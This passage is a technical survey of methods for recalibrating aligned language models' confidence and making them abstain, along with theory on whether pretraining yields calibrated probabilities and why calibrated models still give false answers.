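Training a model to abstain or to report its confidence takes a full training run, and the run can collapse or reward the wrong behaviour. Developers may not need that run if the base model's probabilities were well calibrated and alignment merely distorted them. They could align the model as usual, let it answer every question, and correct its confidence afterwards. A filter outside the model would then withhold any answer whose confidence fell below a threshold.

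This arrangement lets developers choose a threshold for each use. With the same model, a medical service could withhold answers below 95% confidence and a quiz app could withhold those below 40%. It also avoids stale labels, because recalibration done after all other training is based on the model that people will use. If developers train the model further, they can recalibrate it without repeating the alignment.

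### Temperature scaling

The smallest repair changes one number. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and converts these scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit z by the same temperature, τ:

p(answer i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ τ) ÷ sum over all answers j of exp(zⱼ ÷ τ)

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10%, or odds of 9 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so they become 3 to 1 and the model's confidence in "yes" falls to 75%. "Yes" is still the more likely answer, so its accuracy doesn't change.

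To choose the temperature, developers collect questions with known answers and find the value that gives the lowest average −log p(correct answer). This takes very little computation, but in fields such as medicine only experts can supply the correct answers.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, replace the labels with the base model. Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), gives the same unlabelled multiple-choice questions to the base model and the aligned model. It then finds the temperature that brings the aligned model's probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by the KL divergence:

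sum over options of p(base) × log(p(base) ÷ p(aligned))

DACA uses only the questions on which both models choose the same option. On the rest, the base model's confidence is about a different answer. Suppose the base model gives "no" 60% and "yes" 40%, while the aligned model gives "yes" 90%. To match the base model, the aligned model's confidence in "yes" would have to fall to 40%, but with two options, no temperature can push the preferred one below 50%. The closest match is an infinite temperature, which gives 50% to each. Including questions like this raises the fitted temperature and makes the aligned model underconfident on everything.

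Copying the base model's confidence exactly can also make the aligned model underconfident, even when the base model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the aligned model is right 60% of the time and the base model 30%. The aligned model's average confidence would then be 6 percentage points below its accuracy.

The table gives the ECE, in percent, averaged over the 57 subjects of MMLU.

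| Aligned model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling with labels | DACA, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.4 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.7 | 9.7 | 8.6 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 16.2 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12.9 | 8.4 | 7.8 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labelled data. The comparison somewhat favours DACA, because the labelled method fitted a separate temperature for each subject from few labelled questions.

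DACA chooses its temperature using only the questions on which the base and aligned models agree, but applies it to all questions. In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a way to use the disagreements too. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which option it favours at each one. When the two models agreed, their estimates stayed close throughout, and the aligned model was simply more confident at the end. When they disagreed, the estimates separated sharply at an intermediate layer.

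The new method, Dual-Align, adds a second target for such questions. Starting at the layer where the models separate, it calculates how evenly each model's support for its answer is spread over the remaining layers. The measure is an entropy, −sum of q × log q, where q is each layer's share of the support. In the aligned model, extreme confidence tended to go with unusually low entropy, a pattern the base model didn't have. The loss for each question is

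(1 − w) × KL divergence + w × (aligned model's entropy − base model's entropy)²,

where w is the size of the jump in disagreement at the separating layer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is still a single temperature, so Dual-Align improves on DACA only by choosing a better one.

On all of MMLU, the method reduced Llama-3.1-8B's ECE from 10.8% to 2.9%, compared with 7.8% for DACA and 1.5% for temperature scaling with labels. On Gemma-3-27B, it reduced ECE from 23.8% to 5.2%, the same as temperature scaling with labels, while DACA reduced it to 16.8%. Matching final probabilities on all questions without the entropy target left Llama's ECE at 10.3%, close to the uncorrected 10.8%. This supports the argument that disagreements make simple matching unreliable.

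Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, dispense with the temperature and take the confidence from the base model itself. This also works for free-text answers. The aligned model writes an answer, and the base model then reads the question and the answer and assigns a probability to each token. The confidence is the average:

confidence = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum over tokens of p(base)

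If an answer has three tokens and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence is 0.6.

Running a second model on every answer is expensive, so the researchers also built a cheaper version. It learns a linear projection that converts the aligned model's final internal state into an estimate of the base model's state on the same text, and then applies the base model's output layer. Training the projection requires questions but no reference answers. These are the ECEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

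| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.173 | 0.453 | 0.526 | 0.107 |
| BaseCal, running the base model | 0.031 | 0.246 | 0.296 | 0.038 |
| BaseCal, projection | 0.039 | 0.249 | 0.313 | 0.034 |
| Temperature scaling with labels | 0.023 | 0.046 | 0.091 | 0.031 |

On TriviaQA and MMLU, the base model was almost as useful as labels. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, the gap between confidence and accuracy was still 25 to 31 percentage points, because this repair inherits the base model's errors and the base model was poorly calibrated on those two datasets. Larger models did better. On TriviaQA, running the base model gave an ECE of 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

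Labels lost their advantage when the questions changed. When a temperature fitted on one question-answering dataset was used on another, ECE was worse by 0.089 on average than on the original dataset. The right temperature depends on the model's accuracy, which differs between datasets. The projection was about as well calibrated on new datasets as on the ones it was trained on. Developers should probably use labels if they have them for the kind of question their users will ask, but the base model is a safer reference if they can't predict the questions.

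### Changing the aligned model's weights

None of these repairs changes what the aligned model answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, go further and mix its weights with the base model's. In the simplest version, each weight in the new model is

(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × aligned weight,

so λ = 0 gives the base model, λ = 1 gives the aligned model and λ = 0.5 gives the midpoint. Their main experiments follow an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line, but both versions gave similar results. Mixing requires no training, no labels and no graphics processors.

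The mixed models were often better calibrated than the aligned model and at least as accurate. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a Llama-3.1-8B mixture with λ = 0.7 had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the aligned model. The mixture answered 33.0% of the questions correctly, the aligned model 29.1%, and the base model 31.5%. On BIG-Bench Hard, λ = 0.9 reduced ECE from 0.198 to 0.074 and left accuracy almost unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best mixture for both the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models scored more than four percentage points higher than the aligned model.

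These figures come from the mixtures that did best on each benchmark, so part of the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Developers still need labelled questions to pick the best λ, although Hu and colleagues found that 0.5 was a reasonable default.

Averaging also undoes some of the alignment. As the share of base weights rose, the models followed instructions less well and produced more toxic text. No mixture was less safe than the base model, but that is a low standard for a product. The researchers advise full safety testing before deployment.

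*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the aligned model's overconfidence to preference collapse, in which alignment concentrates nearly all the probability on one response. Its remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), trains the aligned model further on multiple-choice questions with the ordinary loss, −log p(correct option). The training used 3,000 labelled questions and two A100 graphics processors.

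The researchers also ask when such training can succeed without a loss of accuracy. They imagine all the versions of a model that are perfectly calibrated and take the accuracy of the best one as a critical threshold. A model below this threshold is in the "calibratable" regime and can in principle reach an ECE of zero without becoming less accurate. A model above it is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where it can reach zero only by giving up some accuracy. For a reasonably well-trained model, they bound the ECE at

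ECE ≤ 2 × |critical accuracy − model's accuracy|.

If the critical accuracy is 60% and the model's is 55%, for example, the ECE should be at most 10%.

"Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models" finds that aligned models usually start in the calibratable regime, and that heavy fine-tuning can push them out of it. For models pushed out, it proposes RCFT, a regularized version of its calibration-aware fine-tuning. RCFT trains the model on the text of the questions as well as the answers, and adds a penalty for miscalibration. To calculate the penalty, it groups the training questions by the model's confidence, measures the accuracy of each group, and pulls the confidence towards that accuracy.

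| Model | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT | Accuracy: aligned / CFT / RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% | 9.0% | 62% / 64% / 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% | 43% / 45% / 60% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% | 9.9% | 62% / 66% / 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% | 63% / 65% / 83% |

CFT reduced ECE from 14–20% to 2–7%, and accuracy rose slightly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the fine-tuned models' responses beat the original models' 46% to 62% of the time, so the training did little harm to their general usefulness. On ARC-Challenge, a science test not included in the training data, CFT calibrated two of the models clearly better than temperature scaling did and the other two slightly worse.

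RCFT's large gains in accuracy didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, where it was about as accurate as CFT. The gains probably came from fitting the three training datasets closely. The theory has limited practical use because nobody knows how to calculate the critical accuracy for a real model. It also doesn't limit an outside filter, which can reach an ECE of zero at any accuracy by giving every answer the same confidence.

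### Filters compared with trained abstention

Two studies from October 2026 compare an outside filter with a model trained to abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* did this with Qwen3-14B on short factual questions. The researchers tested four reinforcement learning recipes, with three runs of each, and two ways of filtering the original model's answers:

- The calibrated filter takes P(True), the original model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and rescales it using 500 labelled questions.
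- The learned selector is a small add-on to the model that learns to recognize correct answers. It trained on 8,000 of the model's answers to 2,000 questions and then went through the same rescaling.

They tested every method at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the reinforcement learning runs had not used. Always abstaining scores zero on their scale. They did not use NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that supplies no passages, for training or calibration.

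| Method | TriviaQA score | Answered | Wrong when answering | NQ-Open score | Answered | Wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79% | 43% | −0.279 | 57% | 74% |
| Best reinforcement learning recipe | 0.009 | 28% | 22% | −0.023 | 10% | 49% |
| Filter before rescaling | −0.075 | 71% | 36% | −0.229 | 51% | 70% |
| Calibrated filter | 0.024 | 20% | 23% | −0.031 | 11% | 64% |
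| Learned selector | 0.042 | 31% | 15% | −0.012 | 10% | 43% |

The learned selector performed best on both datasets. Its three training runs also took only 1.9 hours on a single machine, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement learning runs. Preparing the answers for both filters took another 1.8 hours. But the reinforcement learning test was small, with only 504 questions per run, and its results varied widely between runs, so it doesn't show what a larger effort could achieve.

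Rescaling turned the simple filter's TriviaQA score from negative to positive, but it couldn't improve the ranking of answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.779 after rescaling, while the learned selector raised it to 0.852. The difference mattered most at the stricter threshold, where the rescaled filter released only two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers. The selector released 21% of the 2,000, and 89% of those it released were correct.

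The same limit applies to temperature scaling. With two options, it never changes how a model's answers rank by confidence, and with more options any change in the ranking is incidental. The papers on DACA and BaseCal both report higher accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold, but this is weak evidence of better selection. Lowering an overconfident model's confidence leaves fewer answers above the threshold, and those would tend to be more accurate even if the ranking stayed the same.

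No method did better than always abstaining on NQ-Open, partly because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong when they used different wording. When the researchers corrected the grades in a sample they had checked by hand, the selector's score rose from −0.012 to −0.004. Even so, a filter trained and calibrated on one dataset isn't reliable on another.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, address a weakness in such comparisons. A lower error rate may show only that a model answers fewer questions. They therefore adjust each filter until it answers exactly as many questions as the model trained to abstain. At a given coverage c, the error rate among answers is

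(original error rate ÷ c) − A − ((1 − c) ÷ c) × D.

Here A is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of answers given, and D is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model originally gets 60 of 100 questions wrong, and after training it answers 50 of the 100 and abstains on the rest. If 45 of the 50 abstentions replace wrong answers, 15 errors remain and the error rate is 30%. If training also corrects 5 of those errors, the error rate falls to 20%.

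One study separates learning to abstain from learning to answer. The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with the TruthRL reward on three factual datasets. On average, 84.3% of the trained models' abstentions were on questions the original models had got wrong. The figure was about the same, 84.6%, for a filter that used semantic entropy on the original models, but only 59.5% for one based on plain token probabilities. The TruthRL models still made fewer errors at the same coverage, mainly because the training had improved their answers.

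The alternative, called TAPS, is to train the model only to answer correctly and add a filter afterwards. The filter can be a simple probe that estimates from the trained model's internal state whether its answer is right. The reinforcement learning used eight A100 GPUs, four of them to run the model that graded the answers. The table shows the average error rate among answers when each filter matches the coverage of the method in the first column. UCPO is a variant of reinforcement learning that adjusts the reward for abstaining as training proceeds.

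| Trained abstention method | Its error rate | Probe on the original model | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

A filter on the unchanged model beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but not TruthRL. TAPS beat all three on average. It led TruthRL by only 1.5 percentage points across three versions of the TruthRL reward, and that lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models.

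TAPS has a clearer advantage in controlling coverage. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstention from −0.5 to 0.5 moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases, while a filter can be set to any coverage without retraining. Developers can also put a filter on a model trained to abstain. With Qwen3-8B, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but the filter couldn't recover answers to questions the model had declined.

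The best-performing filters in both studies were trained on labelled answers. Neither study tested DACA, BaseCal or any other method that uses the base model as a reference, so the case for filters is stronger than the case for recovering the base model's confidence.

### Where repairs fall short

Many repairs depend on access that companies have to their own models but outsiders don't. BaseCal needs the base model's output layer, and averaging needs the full weights of both the base and aligned models, but companies rarely release base versions of their leading models. Outsiders may still be able to use DACA, because the base model can come from a different family. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, Luo and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 21.2% to 7.0%. They needed GPT-4o's probabilities for the answer options, and not every provider reveals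 such probabilities.

A base model's probabilities are also a poor guide to anything the aligned model learned later. If the aligned model learned a new fact in post-training, the base model will give the correct answer a low probability, and a filter that relies on that probability may withhold the answer. DACA leaves such questions out when it chooses a temperature, so the temperature may not suit them. The problem could be greater for models that reach their answers through long reasoning, which the BaseCal experiments left out. A probe fitted to the finished model avoids this problem but requires labels. Developers have to refit the probe after further training, since training for accuracy often weakened the older confidence signals in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, especially for Llama.

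Finally, a filter doesn't teach the model to express doubt. It can replace an answer with "I don't know" or print a percentage beside it, which is enough for short factual questions. But a long answer may contain nine sound claims and one guess, and a single score doesn't show the reader which claim to doubt. A model working through a task in many steps would also need to detect its uncertainty along the way, so that it could look something up or ask the user before continuing. Almost all the evidence for these repairs comes from multiple-choice questions and short answers, which require neither ability. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can also run it without the filter and get the same confident guesses as before.

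## Whether pretraining already produces calibrated uncertainty

A developer can use a base model's confidence estimates only if they are well calibrated, meaning that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration also affects when to start training for uncertainty. If ordinary next-token training already produces good calibration, a special pretraining objective such as [IDK] has less to add. Otherwise, there is a stronger reason to intervene while the model is acquiring its knowledge.

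OpenAI's GPT-4 chart covers calibration only on multiple-choice questions, where a single letter is the whole answer. In open conversation, a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The training loss treats these as three different strings, so it isn't obvious that training on tokens should produce accurate probabilities for the meaning they share.

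### Confidence in meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested this by sampling in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They showed a model five worked examples and asked it each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They grouped the responses by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and its share of the samples is the semantic confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if it correctly answers 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%, and likewise at every other level.

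Their explanation of why training might produce this starts from a model that isn't calibrated. Suppose that on some group of questions its semantic confidence is 70%, but it is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every string that expresses the favoured answer by 0.64 and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, which lowers the confidence to 60%. The part of the average loss that this changes is

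before: −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3 = 0.696

after: −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673.

The adjusted model has a lower loss, although it has learned no new facts. Pretraining reduces loss, so it should remove miscalibration that is this easy to correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. The slope of the loss at the start of an adjustment equals the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.1 in the example, so the loss can be at its lowest point only if the gap is zero. They also prove an approximate version, in which no such adjustment would lower a nearly calibrated model's loss by much. The possible reduction is roughly proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of ten percentage points adds 0.023 to the loss per question, but a gap of one point adds only about 0.0002,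 so training lowers the loss very little by removing small errors.

The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. An earlier theorem about neural networks supports a weaker claim, that the best network of a given size can't be improved by adjustments that somewhat smaller networks could represent. Training doesn't necessarily find that best network.

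Nakkiran and colleagues must also explain when an adjustment is easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely overall, it has to change the probabilities of the opening words of its answers. In the example, the probability of an opening that always leads to the favoured answer must be multiplied by 0.64, and that of an opening that leads there half the time by 0.82. The model therefore has to predict how likely each opening is to lead to that answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make the right changes if it had these predictions, but they do not prove that training would find this adjustment.

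This leads to a testable prediction. A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct answer.

### Results for base models

The experiments covered Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and response style. GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2 contain math problems, while TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models. Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four datasets when they answered directly, in a few words or a full sentence, but many of the post-trained versions were not.

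The table gives the calibration error of three Qwen3 base models on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't sort answers into separate bins.

| Base model | Short answer | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |

Calibration didn't improve with size or accuracy. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were already well calibrated when they answered directly. They were right less often than large models, but they were also less confident.

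Base models became underconfident on the mathematics problems when they reasoned before answering. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. If 30 of 50 attempts agree on an answer, the semantic confidence is 60%, although that answer may be right nearly every time. This miscalibration fits the theory, because a model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

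Nakkiran and colleagues tested this explanation by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of its model's final answers to GSM8K questions without generating any intermediate steps. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on did this well and poorly calibrated where it did badly. The test covered only 15 combinations of model and response style, and nearly all the bad cases involved step-by-step reasoning, so it mostly confirms one large difference between reasoning and direct answers. The exception was the smallest model's full-sentence answers, which were poorly predicted and poorly calibrated.

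Many current systems reason at length before they answer, so the failure under reasoning limits how much developers can rely on pretraining for calibration. Underconfidence is less dangerous than overconfidence, but it would make a system with a fixed confidence threshold withhold many correct answers.

The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect poorer calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because a model that has learned to repeat a popular mistake will be confident in it.

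Ordinary users also cannot see semantic confidence, because they see one response rather than 50. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, did not test stated confidence in untrained base models because such models had performed poorly in early experiments when asked for it. Pretraining can therefore produce good probabilities without teaching a model to report them.

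### Base models as judges of their own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had found signs of this ability several years earlier. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* studied Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed all the options with letter labels. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Semantic calibration did not improve with size, perhaps because the task was different or the models were newer.

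Kadavath and colleagues then replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples didn't help. To choose among concrete options, a model only has to compare them, but "none of the above" requires it to decide whether any of them is good enough. Abstention requires a similar decision, so good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions doesn't show that a model can make that decision.

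The researchers next had the models estimate the probability that their own answers to open questions were correct, a method called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated more than 50% likely to be right were much more accurate than its answers overall. The examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well the model separated right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that the base model already had much of the relevant information but needed examples to express it as calibrated probabilities.

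The models also judged an answer better when they first saw five of their own answers to the question, including the one being judged. Disagreement among the answers was evidence that any one of them might be wrong. This helped with short factual answers, but less with computer programs and worked mathematics, where two correct solutions can look quite different. All the models were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own, because a model's own wrong answers are ones it assigned enough probability to generate.

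### How calibration changes during pretraining

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* tracked a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining. On ordinary text, the model's next-token predictions became well calibrated very early and stayed that way while its accuracy continued to rise.

Calibration on facts took longer. The researchers tested this by having the model predict the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage. During the first thousand steps, the model got almost none right, however confident it was. Further training and larger models helped more with this task than with ordinary text. On MMLU, accuracy stayed close to chance while calibration error mostly fell, apart from a small rise at the final checkpoint. Larger Pythia models were better calibrated on MMLU because they were less confident, but they were no better at choosing the right answer.

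One small study found that calibration worsened slightly later in training. Durai (2025), in *Phases of Uncertainty*, trained GPT-2 models for 3,000 steps in five separate runs. As the models became more confident, their average ECE rose from 0.0049 to 0.0058 on text like their training data and from 0.033 to 0.040 on news articles. The change was consistent across runs, but even the larger increase is under one percentage point. This is weak evidence for stopping pretraining early, and results from such short runs may not carry over to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

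Discrimination also appears early. Wang and colleagues trained add-ons to report the confidence of Olmo 3 7B on TriviaQA. An add-on trained and tested at a checkpoint 10% of the way through pretraining reached an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.885 for one trained and tested at the end. The early add-on scored 0.870 on the finished model, but the late one scored only 0.671 on the early checkpoint. These results, from a single training run for each add-on, suggest that some internal signs of uncertainty form early and persist, while others appear only later.

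But a confidence score can have a good AUROC while having little to do with the model's current knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured confidence as agreement among candidate answers from checkpoints of three models, Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and Marin 8B. On trivia questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90. They then replaced it with an earlier checkpoint's confidence in its own answer to the same question. On TriviaQA, the AUROC was still about 0.83 to 0.85, even though the replacement did not depend on the later checkpoint or its answer. Much of the AUROC therefore came from identifying which questions are generally hard.

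To remove this advantage, the researchers selected questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. The correct checkpoint was more confident in only about 63% to 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. These figures give equal weight to facts gained and facts lost during training, and count ties as half. After pretraining, a model's confidence is thus a useful guide to how difficult a question is in general, but a weaker guide to whether the model can currently answer it correctly. A system deciding whether to answer one obscure question mainly needs to predict whether its own answer will be correct.

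### Why a calibrated model still gives false answers

Suppose a model assigns 30% probability to its best answer to a question and 10% to each of seven other answers, and these are the true chances that each answer is right. If the model always gives its best answer, it is wrong 70% of the time. If it samples from its probabilities, it is wrong 84% of the time, because it often picks a less likely answer. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases. They would justify abstaining, but next-token training doesn't require the model to abstain when its best answer is improbable.

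In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a released chat model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differences between the answers showed that the model was guessing, but each answer by itself looked like a fact.

Their theory explains why a base model would produce such guesses even if its training text contained no errors. It compares writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the statements to be judged are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones chosen at random. One can use a language model for this task by labeling a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible false statements.

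Every mistake on this test corresponds to false statements in the model's own writing. One mistake is to give a false statement a probability above the threshold. The model then writes that statement at least as often as it would if it chose among all false statements at random. The other mistake is to give a true statement a probability below the threshold. If such statements make up 30% of the corpus, then statements below the threshold also make up 30% of a calibrated model's output. Nearly all of that 30% must be false, because there are few true statements compared with false ones and each of those below the threshold has a tiny probability.

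Adding the two kinds of mistake gives the bound

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of true statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ.

The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up half of the test. The middle term is small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

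Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration. If we multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some factor and rescale so that all probabilities sum to one, the initial slope of the loss has size δ, so whenever δ isn't zero, a simple adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. But δ is a much weaker measure than ECE because it uses only one threshold. A model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a δ of zero without having learned anything.

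### Facts that appear only once

The bound is easiest to apply to facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other information. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. They prove that, with 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (fewest wrong answers to any question) − (35 + 6 log N) ÷ √N − δ,

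where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear once and there are 100 million examples, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. A model with a δ near zero must then give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. With only 10,000 examples, the correction for sample size is about 90 points and the bound says nothing.

Facts seen only once matter because they indicate how many facts the model has never seen, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the sightings in a bird survey are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of species not yet on the list. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, roughly a fifth of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and its best guess for each has a 1 in 365 chance of being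 right.

The theorem allows the training text to include "I don't know". Each question can have its own probability of receiving that response, which is not included in the singleton rate or the error rate. More of these responses can therefore lower the bound only if they replace answers. If developers replaced half of the birthdays that appear once with "I don't know", the singleton rate would fall from 20% to 10%. A model that imitated the new corpus would guess less often, but it would also lose the only record of those birthdays.

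A model that never gives a false answer must have a large δ, at least 0.18 in the example with 100 million birthdays. Most users would prefer a model that gives the birthdays it has learned and answers "I don't know" to every other question. But "I don't know" would appear far more often in its output than in the corpus, so its output would no longer match the distribution it was trained to imitate.

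Such a model can still be well calibrated in the sense that matters to users. If it gives birthdays with 99% confidence and 99% of them are right, its confidence is accurate. The theorem shows that avoiding false statements conflicts with imitating the corpus, but it doesn't show that a model has to misreport its confidence to be truthful.

The theorem makes several unrealistic assumptions: that the training text contains no errors, that there is only one way to state each fact, and that the training examples are valid responses to the same mix of questions that people later ask. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to make more errors when these assumptions do not hold. But many real facts are easier to guess than the theorem assumes. A person's name may hint at their nationality, for example, so a model can do better than chance on people who do not appear in its training text. A model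 may also make fewer errors if users ask mostly about well-known people. The singleton rate is therefore a rough guide to how often a deployed model will be wrong.

### Reducing errors by making a model miscalibrated

If miscalibration can lower the bound, perhaps developers can introduce it deliberately. Miao and Kearns (2025) tested this first with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained the models on short records from the film database IMDb, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often records were repeated, and as the share that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the models' rate of false records rose from about 0% to 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the rate of false records could stay below the share of records seen once.

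They then counted 312 records, about 6% of the total, one extra time. In some cases, this halved the rate of false records. The effect was strongest when many facts appeared only once. It disappeared when the researchers repeated every record, because that leaves the proportions unchanged.

Results for neural language models were mixed. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on 10,000 invented biographies. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training reduced false statements by about 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly level after the repetition began, but it kept improving in a run without repetition, so the model ended up less accurate than it would have been otherwise.

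In two GPT-2 models, repetition late in training increased false statements. Repetition at the start reduced them by only 8% to 10%, and repetition at both points had little effect in any of the four models. The GPT-2 results are more relevant because most current chat models also use a single network to predict each token from those before it. These were also fine-tuning experiments, so they don't show what repetition would do during pretraining.

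The method probably works by changing which facts a model writes about. Repetition makes the model more confident in the repeated facts, so it writes about them more often and about facts it has barely learned less often. That can reduce errors when it writes freely, which is how Miao and Kearns measured them. It is less useful when a user asks about a particular obscure person, since the model can't switch to a more familiar one. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

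### What this means for the pretraining objective

The bound applies to any model that imitates its corpus, so better optimization of the ordinary objective won't remove all guesses about rare facts. To remove the rest, the model has to be made to abstain more often than people do in writing. A different pretraining objective, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or an outside filter could do this, and the theorem doesn't imply that any of them is better than the others.

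How often a model abstains also depends on how its response is chosen. Suppose 10% of the answers in the corpus to questions about obscure people's birthdays are "I don't know" and the rest are dates that begin with the month. A model that has learned these proportions gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each month about 7.5%. With the same knowledge and probabilities, it names a date 90% of the time if it samples but abstains every time if it always picks the most likely opening.

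The [IDK] objective has a similar feature because it caps the target probability of [IDK] at one half. A model that fitted this target exactly would still guess at least half the time if it sampled, and would abstain reliably only if it took the most likely token.

The case for a special objective is therefore mainly practical. When an ordinary base model answers directly, sampling can already recover much of what an [IDK] token provides, as the Mistral-7B results suggested, but it takes more computation per question. Neither approach has been shown to work for long reasoning, where the base model's calibration fails and [IDK] training has not been tested.

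Changing the pretraining objective could also interfere with recalibration after alignment. DACA and BaseCal use the base model's probabilities as a reference because ordinary pretraining fits them to the corpus. An objective that moves probability from real answers to an abstention token changes that reference, so developers would need to check that the remaining probabilities are still accurate enough to correct the aligned model's.

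## How alignment changes a model's probabilities

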